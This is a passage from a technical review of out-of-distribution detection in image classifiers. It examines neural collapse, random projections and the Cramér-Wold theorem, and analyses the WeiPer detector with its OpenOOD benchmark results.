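The class directions can help detect OOD images because ID images have large coordinates along them and OOD images often don't. Granz and colleagues plotted two logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that most CIFAR-100 images lay near zero, though some extended into the cluster of a known class. *NECO* reports that the mean of the OOD features becomes nearly perpendicular to the ID class means during training.

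Liu and Qin attribute this to training. The loss pushes the features of training images away from the origin until their class means form the symmetric arrangement, and the features of new images from the same source tend to land in similar positions. Training doesn't push OOD features outwards in the same way, so they tend to stay closer to the origin. Collapse also makes ID features similar in length across classes, as *BootOOD* (2025) points out, so an unusually short feature vector is noticeable whichever class the network predicts.

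The symmetric arrangement of the class means also keeps some coordinates small. Suppose an OOD image shares some features with five of the ten classes, and its centred feature vector is the average of those five class means. With a = 6, an ID image has a coordinate of 6 along its own class direction. The OOD image has a coordinate of only 0.67 along each of the five class directions, because the class means partly cancel out, and −0.67 along each of the other five.

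Another explanation is that individual features measure how strongly learned patterns are present. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so z is shorter and the top logit is lower. According to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors succeed mainly because OOD images lack familiar features, not because the network represents what is new in them. In support of this, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) note in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* that last-layer activations are usually much smaller for new classes than for training images.

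The hypothesis implies that a detector may flag a partly hidden familiar object as OOD, because some of the object's usual features are missing. The detector may also miss an unknown object pictured next to a dog, because the dog's features can keep the logit high.

New classes that share many features with known ones are also a problem. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap," in which a network tends to mistake such classes for known ones with high confidence. The projections of their activations onto the class directions aren't near zero, so those directions are least reliable for detecting the OOD data most similar to the known classes.

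Errors of this kind fit the hypothesis, but other evidence suggests that it is incomplete. Sivaprasad and Fritz combined a familiarity score with a second score that measures how much of an image the network's computation does not account for. The combination averaged an AUROC of 95.3% across eight benchmarks, compared with 93.8% for the best earlier method. New content therefore provides information that familiarity does not capture. However, they measured new content in the image or in earlier layers, so the result does not show that z contains this information.

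Yang and colleagues compared the length of the part of z that lies outside the leading subspace for ID and OOD images. In 38 of 40 runs with ordinary training, this part was longer on average for OOD images. This suggests that OOD images don't differ only by lacking familiar features, since that alone would give no reason to expect more activity outside the leading subspace.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that some OOD images lie close to ID images in the class subspace and differ from them only in the residual. Their main example is a CIFAR-100 classifier given handwritten digits from MNIST. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training features had an FPR95 of 31.3%, and scoring the leading subspace and the residual separately cut this to 2.3%.

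The paper's results table makes MNIST a poor example, however. The energy score, which uses only the logits, had an FPR95 of 0.01% on MNIST, so the digits must differ clearly from ID images within the weight span. SVHN fits the paper's argument better, because the energy score had an FPR95 of 87.2% there, compared with 42.1% for the distance-based detector and 32.0% for the separate scoring.

### Incomplete collapse

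Training often stops before collapse is complete, but the general pattern appears earlier. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that researchers have seen the trend towards collapse before full convergence in many architectures and tasks. The remaining within-class variance can still be large, especially for test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 whose features collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training set did not show the same collapse on test images.

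Papyan and colleagues also trained without data augmentation, which randomly alters training images. The CIFAR networks that Granz and colleagues tested were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, so their results may not match the ideal spectrum as closely.

The amount of collapse varies greatly between datasets. Yang and colleagues measured it for ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets, using the share of variance that lies within classes and the effective rank. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions among which the variance is divided. If q_i is the share of variance along component i, it equals

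exp(−q_1 log q_1 − q_2 log q_2 − …),

which gives exactly 9 for nine equal eigenvalues and no other variance.

On six datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. At most 7% of the variance lay within classes on five of these, but the share was 65% on the sixth, a set of yoga poses with four classes. On a dataset of rocks, the effective rank was about 62 times the number of classes, and 89.5% of the variance lay within classes. On a dataset of waste, the effective rank was about 13 times the number of classes, and 77.2% of the variance lay within classes. Images of the same class vary a great deal in these last two datasets, so variation within classes can dominate even the leading components.

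However, the effective rank is sensitive to small variances. In the CIFAR-10 example above, the effective rank would be about 54, despite the sharp boundary after the ninth component. A high effective rank therefore doesn't rule out a clear class subspace.

Recent papers disagree about whether collapse helps OOD detection. Yang and colleagues argue that it can hurt, because a fully collapsed network may no longer represent properties that would reveal an OOD image. They trained networks to retain some of the non-class information in DINOv2, a model trained on varied images. This raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 runs and cut the FPR95 of three distance-based detectors on far OOD data by 11 to 13 percentage points. The result supports their explanation, but DINOv2 also supplied new information, so the higher rank may not account for all of the improvement.

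*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also found that forcing the features of each class into a tighter cluster made OOD detection worse. But *NECO* cites experiments by Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapsed networks detect OOD data better, while Yang and colleagues cite the same group as evidence that nearly collapsed features make detection harder. Tight clusters make it easier to detect an image that lies outside them, but only if the network still represents whatever makes the image different.

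### Many classes, or more classes than features

The boundary between leading and trailing components also becomes less clear as the number of classes grows. The total between-class variance is a² however many classes there are, so each class direction gets a smaller share. With a = 6 and s² = 0.03 as before, the ideal spectrum changes as follows:

| Classes | Leading components | Variance of each | Ratio to a trailing component |
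|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.03 | 134 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.39 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.07 | 2.2 |

Real networks may partly offset this by moving the class means further apart. But with a ratio near 2, a few directions with high within-class variance are enough to mix the two groups of components.

Experiments also show weaker clusters when there are more classes. Granz and colleagues plotted projections onto directions near the class weights and saw separate class clusters for CIFAR-10, but for CIFAR-100 the clusters merged into the larger mass of other images. They suggest this is because each class is a smaller share of the data. Liu and Qin found weaker clustering in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and this is partly why they added the length of the feature vector to their score.

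The symmetric arrangement of C class means needs C − 1 dimensions, so it is impossible when a network has fewer features than that. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that researchers often test on ImageNet, has 768 features, but ImageNet's thousand classes would need 999. The model's class means therefore cannot all be equally far apart, and they may span the whole feature space. If they do, there is no residual outside the class subspace, and knowing that the signal lies in that subspace doesn't rule out any directions.

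Granz and colleagues suspect that some features of ViT-B/16 have to serve two classes while others serve only one, and suggest this may be why their detector does worse on that network. But a shortage of features alone does not explain their plots. The class clusters were visible for ViT-B/16 but not for ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, more than enough for a thousand classes.

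## Why random projections show little of the difference

PCA needs the training features to find its directions. A simpler option is to draw a direction w at random, without using the data or the classifier, and compute w · z for every image. A random projection usually shows much less of the difference between ID and OOD images than a leading component does, even though the Cramér-Wold theorem, mentioned earlier, appears to guarantee that random directions are enough.

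### What the Cramér-Wold theorem guarantees

In its full form, the theorem says that a distribution's one-dimensional projections, taken over all directions, determine it completely. Bélisle, Massé and Ransford (1997), in *When Is a Probability Measure Determined by Infinitely Many Projections?*, derive this from the characteristic function,

φ(t) = the average of exp(i t · z).

φ(t) depends on t only through t · z, so the distribution of the projection onto t determines φ everywhere on the line through t and the origin. These lines together cover the whole space, so the distributions of all the projections determine φ, which in turn determines the distribution of z.

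Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford proved a sharper form of the Cramér–Wold theorem in 2007. It applies when the moments m_k, the averages of ‖z‖^k, don't grow too fast, which is true for any bounded features. Two such distributions are equal if they have the same projections on a set of directions with positive measure, meaning that a random direction has some chance of landing in the set. So if the ID and OOD features differ at all, a random direction will show some difference with probability one.

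The theorem sets no minimum size for the difference along a random direction, so a single direction may not be enough. Detecting a KS distance a tenth of the 0.026 in the earlier example would take about a million images in each group, and a difference that small would be even less useful for judging a single image. *Weak convergence from projected laws on a positive-measure set of directions* (2026) extends the theorem to sequences of distributions, but this too is a result about limits.

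The theorem also does not apply to a short list of chosen directions. Granz and colleagues write that "a K-dimensional subset of projections suffices", but this subset has volume in K-dimensional space, so it contains infinitely many directions rather than K. Bélisle and colleagues cite a result by Heppes that no finite number of projections onto lines determines a distribution in the plane if its density is positive on a disk.

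Finitely many projections can be enough to determine a distribution if we already know its family. A Gaussian, for instance, depends only on its mean and covariance matrix Σ. The variance along w is wᵀΣw, so each direction gives one linear equation for the entries of Σ. With 512 features, Σ has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 separate entries, so without further assumptions we would need that many directions. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for mixtures* (2024) proves a related theorem for mixtures of Gaussians, which match a classifier's clustered features more closely than a single Gaussian does.

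Granz and colleagues use the theorem "solely as motivation" and acknowledge that it has no direct implications for their detector. How much of the difference a random direction shows depends on the geometry of the feature space.

### How little of a random direction lies in the class subspace

Let u be a random direction of length one in the 512-dimensional feature space. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 in any set of perpendicular axes, and no axis is favoured, so each squared coordinate averages 1/512. We can choose the axes so that the first nine span the class subspace of the CIFAR-10 classifier. On average, u then has

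9/512 ≈ 1.8%

of its squared length in that subspace. Large exceptions are very rare. The chance that a random direction has more than 10% of its squared length there is less than one in a million.

The same calculation applies to a shift between the ID and OOD means. If the means differ by a vector d, the difference along u is u · d, and its square averages ‖d‖²/512. Projecting onto a typical random direction therefore shrinks the shift by a factor of √512 ≈ 22.6.

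The spread of the data changes too, so this factor alone doesn't show how much harder detection becomes. In the idealised spectrum from the previous section, the nine leading components each have a variance of 4.03 and the other 503 each have 0.03. The total is 51.4, so the variance along a random direction averages 51.4/512 ≈ 0.10, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32. For a mean shift of length 6, the effect depends on where the shift lies:

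| Where the shift lies | Size along its own direction | Typical size along a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| A leading component | 3.0 standard deviations | 0.84 standard deviations |
| A trailing component | 35 standard deviations | 0.84 standard deviations |

For a shift along a leading component, the loss is a factor of about 3.6, much less than 22.6, because the large ID variance shrinks as well. For a shift along a trailing component, it is about 41, because the trailing component has little noise and a random direction mixes in variance from the leading ones. Random directions are therefore even worse at revealing differences in the trailing components than differences between classes.

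Random projection also brings the class clusters closer together. In the same example, two class means are 8.9 apart in the full space, 52 times the within-class standard deviation of 0.17. Along a typical random direction, they are only 0.40 apart, or 2.3 standard deviations. With ten classes on the same axis, many clusters overlap, so an OOD image that lies between the classes in the full space can easily fall inside one of them.

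### Why many random projections look Gaussian

Random projections also tend to hide the shape of the data. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of this result for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

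A random projection can closely resemble a Gaussian even when the original data look nothing like one. In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) projected the 1,001 corners of a simplex in 1,000 dimensions, all equally far from the centre, onto a random plane. The result looked like 1,001 points sampled from a two-dimensional Gaussian.

They also projected three real datasets, each restricted to a single cluster: images of the handwritten digit 1, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the sound "s". Most random projections looked like mixtures of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths, but the leading principal components suggested that non-Gaussian projections also existed. PCA can therefore find structure that most random projections don't show.

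If the ID and OOD projections are both close to Gaussian, they can differ only in position and width. They therefore don't show most of what makes the leading components informative, such as separate spikes for the classes, with OOD images in the gaps between them.

However, Diaconis and Freedman's theorem for general data fits a CIFAR-10 classifier only partly, because it requires most points to have similar lengths and most pairs of points to be nearly perpendicular. In the idealised example, two images from different classes have a cosine of about −0.08, but two images from the same class have a cosine of about 0.70. One pair in ten comes from the same class and is therefore far from perpendicular. With ImageNet's thousand classes, only one pair in a thousand comes from the same class, so the theorem should fit better.

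Dasgupta and colleagues point out the same exception. Data with two well-separated clusters need not look Gaussian after a random projection, because a typical projection can keep the clusters apart. In that case, their theorem is more useful when applied to each cluster separately. If a CIFAR-10 classifier's features collapsed completely, a random projection would show up to ten sharp spikes. In practice, the spikes blur because the remaining within-class variance is large compared with the reduced distances between the class means.

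Granz and colleagues report that projections onto random directions often have similar densities for ID and OOD data. The information that distinguishes the two is probably concentrated in a few directions, which a random direction mostly misses. Granz and colleagues instead suggest that the penultimate layer has limited information compared with the logits, but the logits are computed from z, so z must contain at least as much information.

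### What a histogram of random projections records

A detector can use many random directions instead of one. The gain depends on how the detector combines the results, and pooling them in one histogram loses almost all of that gain.

Suppose the entries of w are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For a fixed image,

w · z = w_1 z_1 + … + w_K z_K

is a sum of independent Gaussian terms with variances z_1², …, z_K². The sum is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and variance

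z_1² + … + z_K² = ‖z‖².

Dasgupta and colleagues prove this as a lemma, with an extra scale factor, on the way to their main theorem.

If we project the same image onto many such directions, a histogram of the results approaches this Gaussian, which depends only on the length of z. An image with z = (3, 4, 0, …, 0) and another with z = (0, 0, 5, 0, …, 0) both have length 5, so both histograms approach a Gaussian with variance 25, even though the feature vectors are perpendicular. With 1,000 directions, the width of the histogram gives the length to within about 2%, and more directions only make this estimate more precise.

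Length can still be useful, since OOD images tend to have shorter feature vectors. Suppose, in the idealised example, that OOD images lie at the overall mean apart from a variance of 0.03 in every direction. Measured from that mean, ID images have a typical length of 7.2 and OOD images one of 3.9. If we score each image by the absolute value of its coordinate along one random direction, the average AUROC is

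(2/π) arctan(7.2/3.9) ≈ 68%.

A single random direction shows little of the difference between the two lengths, but a thousand would measure the lengths accurately enough to separate the groups almost perfectly.

Random projections fail to separate the two groups when their feature vectors have the same typical length. If the OOD features have a variance of 0.10 in every direction instead of 0.03, their typical length is 7.2, the same as for ID images, and the histograms of the two groups look the same. But the part of the feature vector in the class subspace has a length of about 6 for ID images and only about 0.95 for OOD images. The lengths may partly match in real data too, because Yang and colleagues found that the part of the feature vector outside the leading subspace was usually longer for OOD images than for ID images.

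The detector that Granz and colleagues built adds a further problem. It compares each image's histogram with the average histogram of the ID training images, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They add the divergences in both directions. For two Gaussians centred on zero whose variances have the ratio r, the sum is

(r + 1/r)/2 − 1.

The sum is about 0.10 for a feature vector 20% shorter than usual (r = 0.64) and about 0.07 for one 20% longer (r = 1.44). With random directions, the score therefore also marks unusually long feature vectors as suspicious, although these often come from images with strong familiar features.

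### The test with random directions

Granz and colleagues tested what happens when their detector uses random directions. Its normal version uses directions near the class weights, and its full score combines three terms:

- the KL divergence for a histogram of the image's 512 raw activations
- λ₁ times the KL divergence for a pooled histogram of the projections
- λ₂ times an MSP computed from the projections and averaged, which counts in favour of the image being ID.

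For the comparison, they removed the MSP term and replaced the weight-based directions with draws from a standard Gaussian. On the ResNet-18 networks from OpenOOD, the AUROC figures were:

| Directions | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the class weights | 90.53% | 93.15% | 76.68% | 68.95% |
| Random | 69.62% | 75.83% | 70.68% | 67.23% |

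On CIFAR-10, random directions lowered AUROC by 20.9 percentage points for near OOD data and 17.3 points for far OOD data. FPR95 on near OOD data rose from 34.12% to 87.72%. Granz and colleagues conclude that the random version can hardly detect any OOD samples and that the class directions are necessary. The first conclusion is too strong, because an AUROC of 75.83% is well above chance. A score that depends mainly on feature length might produce roughly the same AUROC if the lengths of ID and OOD features overlap.

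The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-100, at 6.0 points for near data and 1.7 points for far data. Removing the MSP term mattered more there, lowering AUROC with weight-based directions from 81.37% to 76.68% on near data and from 79.01% to 68.95% on far data. On CIFAR-10, the same change barely affected AUROC, partly because the MSP term had a weight of only 0.1.

It is unclear whether the random version kept the histogram of raw activations. Granz and colleagues describe this version in one place as their detector with random projections, which suggests that only the directions changed, and in another as using only random projections. This matters because the raw activations don't depend on the chosen directions.

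If the random version kept the raw-activation term and the original settings, the small difference on CIFAR-100 may come from the projection histogram's low weight. It was 0.1, compared with 1 for the raw activations, so changing the directions may have had little effect on the total score. On CIFAR-10 the histogram's weight was 2.5, so an uninformative projection term could have outweighed a useful one. If the random version dropped the raw activations, it measured little more than the length of z on both datasets.

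In either case, the test changes the directions but keeps a scoring method suited to the weight-based ones. The pooled histogram doesn't record which direction produced which value. It can still work for directions near the class weights, because an ID image has high values on the directions near its own class and low values on the others, which gives a similar two-part histogram for every class. Random directions produce no such pattern, so pooling removes nearly all the information except the length of the activation vector.

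The results therefore show that random directions work poorly with a pooled histogram, not that they are useless for OOD detection. To help distinguish between the causes, one could also test a score based only on the length of z and a score that uses the same random directions but keeps their results separate.

### Keeping the projections separate

Suppose we draw 512 random directions and record the results as an ordered list instead of pooling them. If R is the matrix whose rows are these directions, the list is Rz. Random Gaussian directions are linearly independent with probability one, so R has an inverse and

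z = R⁻¹(Rz).

The list therefore contains the same information as the original features, so any detector that works on z could recover z from the list and give the same score.

Fewer directions can also preserve much of the geometry, because the length calculation applies to any fixed vector v, including the difference between two feature vectors. If we project v onto m random directions and average the squared projections, the result is close to ‖v‖², with a typical relative error of √(2/m). With 100 directions this error is about 14%.

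The squared distance between the two vectors of length 5 above is 50. If we subtract their projections along each random direction and average the squared differences, we get about 50. If we instead pool each image's projections into a histogram before comparing them, the two histograms are nearly identical and we can no longer recover the distance.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all distances within a set of points. In one standard version, a random projection can keep every squared distance among n points within a relative error ε if the number of dimensions is at least

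4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

The original number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. For ten class means and one test image, with ε = 0.5, it gives 116 dimensions. For all 50,000 training images it gives 520, more than the original 512 features. The guarantee is conservative, so fewer dimensions often work, but for a network of this size the formula is only useful when we need to preserve only a few distances.

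A detector based on the nearest class mean is such a case. In the idealised example, an ID image has a squared distance of about 15 from its own class mean, while an OOD image near the overall mean has a squared distance of about 51 from every class mean. Estimating these squared distances from 100 random directions gives typical errors of about 2 and 7, so the two groups remain well separated.

### Detectors that use random directions

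Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, built a successful detector for text classifiers on random directions. Their detector, TRUSTED, averages a text's feature vectors over all layers of the network and then measures how central the result is among the training texts of the predicted class. This measure, called integrated rank-weighted depth, takes four steps:

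1. Draw a random direction and project the new text and the training texts of the predicted class onto it.
2. Find the share of the training texts on each side of the new text.
3. Keep the smaller of the two shares.
4. Repeat this for many random directions and average the results.

If 30% of the training projections lie below the new text's projection and 70% above it, that direction contributes 0.30. If the new text's projection lies beyond all of them, the direction contributes 0. A low average means the text is far from the centre of the class and is probably OOD.

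TRUSTED also averages over random directions, but it first ranks each projection against the projections of training data on the same direction. Its score therefore depends on the distance from the centre of the predicted class, whereas a pooled histogram depends on the distance from the origin. In the idealised example, an ID image would have an average depth of 0.25, and an OOD image near the overall mean would have about 0.16. With 1,000 directions, the random error in each average would be less than 0.01.

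Colombo and colleagues report that TRUSTED improved AUROC by about 3 points over earlier methods across more than 51,000 configurations, with three kinds of language model and eight datasets. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, TRUSTED doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, which can be unreliable when there are few training examples.

Random directions may not account for all of this gain, because TRUSTED also uses every layer of the network. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compared the same depth measure with the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity, layer by layer, on a language model trained to classify sentiment. Each score's performance varied considerably between layers and OOD datasets, and the last layer was rarely the best. TRUSTED also uses the final weights to predict the input's class, which determines the comparison group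 but not the directions.

Random projections can also bring features from different layers into a common space. *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2021) does this with pseudo-random matrices that preserve the cosine similarity between vectors. If such a matrix P satisfies PᵀP = I, then

(Px) · (Py) = x · PᵀPy = x · y,

so every inner product stays the same. The method combines the projected features into one vector for each class and scores a new image by its cosine similarity to these vectors. Its random matrices don't need to point towards the classes, because the comparison with the class vectors supplies the class information.

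In some tasks, a random choice of dimensions even does better than PCA. *PaDiM* (2020) detects and locates defects in product photographs by measuring the Mahalanobis distance of each image patch from normal patches at the same position. Its feature vectors have 448 entries, taken from three early layers of a ResNet-18. Keeping 100 principal components gave an average AUROC of 93.5% for locating defects, and keeping 200 gave 95.7%. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen original features instead raised the AUROC by at least 1.3 percentage points.

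Selecting features at random is different from projecting onto random directions, and early-layer features of image patches differ from the penultimate features of a classifier. But the result is evidence against assuming that the directions with the most variance on familiar data are the best for detecting unfamiliar data. PCA keeps the directions in which normal patches vary most, but a defect may be easier to see in a direction where they hardly vary.

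## Projecting onto directions near the class weights

A direction close to a class weight vector keeps much of that vector's class information, while a random direction loses most of it. WeiPer (short for "weight perturbations"), a detector by Granz and colleagues, uses directions between the two. It tilts each class weight vector in many random ways and projects the features onto all the tilted copies.

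### How WeiPer builds its directions

For each class j, with weight vector w_j, the construction has four steps:

1. Draw a noise vector η with K independent standard normal entries.
2. Rescale η to δ times the length of w_j.
3. Add the result to w_j.
4. Repeat this r times with new noise.

The i-th tilted copy of w_j is therefore

w̃_{i,j} = w_j + δ‖w_j‖ · η/‖η‖.

The copies of each class vector form a cone around it. With r = 100 copies per class, a CIFAR-10 classifier has 1,000 directions and an ImageNet classifier has 100,000. The classifier still uses its original weights to make predictions.

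The setting δ controls the angle of the cone. In a high-dimensional space, random noise is almost perpendicular to w_j, so w_j and the noise form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with lengths ‖w_j‖ and δ‖w_j‖. The angle α between w_j and its tilted copy then satisfies tan α = δ, so

α = arctan δ and cos α = 1/√(1 + δ²).

At δ = 2 the angle is about 63 degrees and its cosine is about 0.45. These values assume that the noise is perpendicular to w_j. With 512 features, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.04 in size, which changes the angle by about two degrees either way.

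A random direction has a cosine of about 0.04 with w_j, a tenth of the value for a tilted copy. The class vector accounts for 20% of the tilted copy's squared length and about 0.2% of the random direction's.

That 20% is enough to keep the classes apart. In the earlier idealised CIFAR-10 example, images of class j have coordinate 6 along their class direction and all other images have −0.67. Along a tilted copy of that direction, scaled to length one, these coordinates become about 2.7 and −0.3, and the noise typically shifts each cluster by another 0.24. The gap is about 17 times the within-class standard deviation, compared with 38 times along the class direction itself and 2.3 times for two classes along a random direction. The tilt makes separation worse in this example, so any advantage of tilting must come from something the example leaves out.

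### Why a tilted direction can separate better

Training fits w_j to distinguish class j from the other known classes, and the best direction for distinguishing class j from OOD images may be different. Suppose images of one class centre on (6, −1), where the first axis is the class direction, and some OOD images centre on (4, 1). Both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres are 2 apart along the class direction, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Tilting the direction by 45 degrees to (1, −1) increases the distance to 2.83 and the AUROC to 98%. If we tilt it 45 degrees the other way, to (1, 1), the projected centres coincide and the AUROC drops to 50%.

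Granz and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with one class of a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The OOD images that reach into the class's cluster form a cone. The researchers set the threshold to accept the 5% of ID images with the highest projections. This threshold accepts 1.34% of the OOD images along the class vector and 0.79% along one tilted copy.

The example shows that a tilt can help, but it covers only one class and one randomly tilted copy, so it doesn't show how often tilting helps. The threshold is much stricter than the one for FPR95, so the figures describe only the images with the highest projections.

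A random tilt is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. Averaging doesn't solve this, because the noise cancels out and the average of w̃_{i,j} · z over many repeats tends to w_j · z. WeiPer can therefore gain from many random tilts only through a score that isn't linear in the projections, and Granz and colleagues propose two such scores.

### Averaging the softmax confidence

The simpler score, WeiPer+MSP, treats each repeat as a new final layer. If W̃_i is the matrix of tilted class vectors in repeat i, the score is the average confidence over the r repeats:

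WeiPer+MSP(x) = (1/r) · (MSP(W̃_1 z) + … + MSP(W̃_r z)).

This only works if each class gets its own noise. If every class in a repeat shared one noise vector, and all class vectors had the same length, the noise would add the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. WeiPer+MSP would then be identical to plain MSP. The paper's main formula indexes the noise vectors only by repeat, which suggests shared noise, but the text below it describes a separate vector for each row of the matrix, and the conference slides by Granz and colleagues describe perturbing each row vector r times. Separate noise is therefore the more likely reading, and it fits the gains over MSP in the benchmark results.

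The effect of separate noise on one image is easy to calculate. Each perturbed logit is

w̃_{i,j} · z = w_j · z + δ‖w_j‖ (u · z),

where u is a random direction of length one. Since u · z has mean zero and standard deviation ‖z‖/√K, the noise in the logit has standard deviation

δ‖w_j‖‖z‖/√K.

At δ = 2 and K = 512, the noise is 0.088 · ‖w_j‖‖z‖. Without the constant b_j, which the paper also leaves out, the original logit is ‖w_j‖‖z‖ times the cosine between w_j and z. For an image with a cosine of 0.8, the logit is about nine times as large as the noise. A tilt of 63 degrees changes the logits of a well-aligned image much less than one might expect from the angle, because most of the noise is also perpendicular to z.

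The noise grows with the length of z, so it affects images with the same logits differently. Suppose there are two classes and the top logit leads by 5, which gives an MSP of 99.3%. If the noise raises or lowers the lead by 1 with equal probability, the average MSP is 99.0%. For an image with the same lead but a feature vector three times as long, the noise raises or lowers the lead by 3, and the average falls to 94.0%. The longer vector has the same lead despite its length, so it is less well aligned with the class weights. Liu and Qin found that weaker alignment is more typical of OOD images.

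The noise can also raise MSP. If the two logits are equal, MSP is 50%, but changing their difference by 3 in either direction raises it to 95%. Too much noise can therefore give a high MSP to an image whose logits were nearly equal, which is one reason to expect an intermediate δ to work best.

This calculation also shows a limit of WeiPer+MSP. As with any random projection, the distribution of u · z depends only on the length of z, so as r grows, the average confidence depends on z only through the logits and ‖z‖. Two images with the same logits and ‖z‖ will therefore get the same score, even if their features differ in other ways.

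Granz and colleagues cite the Cramér-Wold theorem as motivation and suggest that many perturbations could make WeiPer+MSP sensitive to the whole distribution of features. The calculation rules this out for the averaged score. With a finite r, the particular directions drawn still have some influence, but it shrinks as r increases. One could test whether that influence matters by adding noise of the right size directly to the logits instead of using tilted vectors.

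### Comparing histograms

The second score, WeiPer+KLD, is based on the observation that ID images produce similar histograms. Most activations of a CIFAR-10 image are close to zero or in a second, higher group. The projections onto the tilted class vectors also form two groups, and for an ID image about one in C of them is high. Granz and colleagues call this pattern a fingerprint, and OOD images deviate from it.

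Before comparing an image's two histograms with the training averages, the detector smooths each one by averaging over neighbouring bins, adds a small constant ε to every bin and rescales the total to one. For a smoothed histogram P and its training average Q, the KL divergences in both directions add up to

D(P, Q) = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) = the sum over bins b of (P_b − Q_b) · log(P_b / Q_b).

Suppose there are three bins, for low, middle and high projections, and the training average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). One new image has the same shares, and another has (0.7, 0.3, 0). The second image's empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so we add ε = 0.025 to each of its bins and rescale, which gives (0.674, 0.302, 0.023). The three bins then contribute 0.02, 0.22 and 0.11, for a divergence of about 0.36. Doing the same for the first image gives a divergence of only 0.006, which is not zero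 because adding ε slightly flattens the image's histogram but not the average.

Written as a formula, the detector's full score is

WeiPer+KLD(x) = D_activations + λ₁ · D_projections − λ₂ · WeiPer+MSP(x).

A high value means that the image is unfamiliar.

With many repeats, the histogram of projections approaches a mixture of C bell curves centred on the logits, with widths proportional to ‖z‖. Like the averaged confidence, it then adds nothing beyond the logits and the feature length. Only the histogram of raw activations can add more, and it doesn't use the class directions, so a good result for WeiPer+KLD is not clear evidence that the signal lies near the class weights. WeiPer+MSP is a more direct test, though part of its gain may come from feature length.

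The share of high projections also shrinks as the number of classes grows, from 10% for CIFAR-10 to 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.1% for ImageNet. This may partly explain why tuning gave the projection histogram much less weight on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Other properties of the histograms must matter too, because the tuned weight on ImageNet was as high as on CIFAR-10.

### Results on the OpenOOD benchmark

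In 2024, Granz and colleagues tested both scores on the OpenOOD networks. They used three trained copies of ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets, and one ResNet-50 and one ViT-B/16 for ImageNet. Because the directions are random, they report the median AUROC over ten draws. The last column gives the best result among the other detectors they compared.

| ID data and network | OOD data | MSP | WeiPer+MSP | WeiPer+KLD | Best other detector |
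|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Near | 88.03% | 89.00% | 90.54% | 90.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Far | 90.73% | 91.42% | 93.12% | 94.60% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Near | 80.27% | 81.32% | 81.37% | 81.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far | 77.76% | 79.95% | 79.01% | 86.98% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Near | 76.02% | 77.68% | 80.05% | 78.17% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Far | 85.23% | 89.33% | 95.54% | 95.74% |
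| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Near | 73.52% | 74.82% | 75.00% | 80.09% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Far | 86.04% | 89.15% | 90.32% | 93.16% |

WeiPer+MSP beats plain MSP in all eight cases, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points, which is the most consistent result in the paper. It also lowers FPR95 from 48.17% to 40.71% on near OOD data for CIFAR-10.

WeiPer+KLD improves on MSP by more than WeiPer+MSP does in most cases, especially on far OOD data for ResNet-50, where AUROC rises by 10.3 points and FPR95 falls from 51.45% to 22.08%. On far OOD data for CIFAR-100, however, WeiPer+KLD does worse than WeiPer+MSP.

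WeiPer+KLD beat the other detectors in two of the eight cases, both with near OOD data. On CIFAR-100 it led by 0.06 points, less than the variation between the three networks. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 it led by 1.88 points over ASH, a detector that prunes and rescales the activations before computing the logits. This lead is large enough to matter in practice, but it comes from a single trained network.

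The paper's text is more favourable to WeiPer+KLD than its tables are. The text describes it as the best detector on all near benchmarks, but the table shows it slightly behind a nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10 and well behind several others on ViT-B/16. The text also places it among the top three on far OOD data for CIFAR-100, whereas the slides by Granz and colleagues rank it 13th. The claim about near benchmarks holds better on average. When Granz and colleagues divided each detector's AUROC by the best AUROC on the same benchmark and averaged the results, WeiPer+KLD came first on near OOD data with 0.988, just ahead of the relative Mahalanobis distance proposed by Ren and colleagues, with 0.984.

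The same caution applies to WeiPer+ReAct, which combines the tilted vectors with ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large activations. Granz and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms ReAct, but it did so in only five of the eight cases. Both results for ResNet-50 were slightly worse. The two methods also differ in more than the tilted vectors, because the standard ReAct detector uses the energy score and WeiPer+ReAct uses MSP.

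### How much to tilt, and how often

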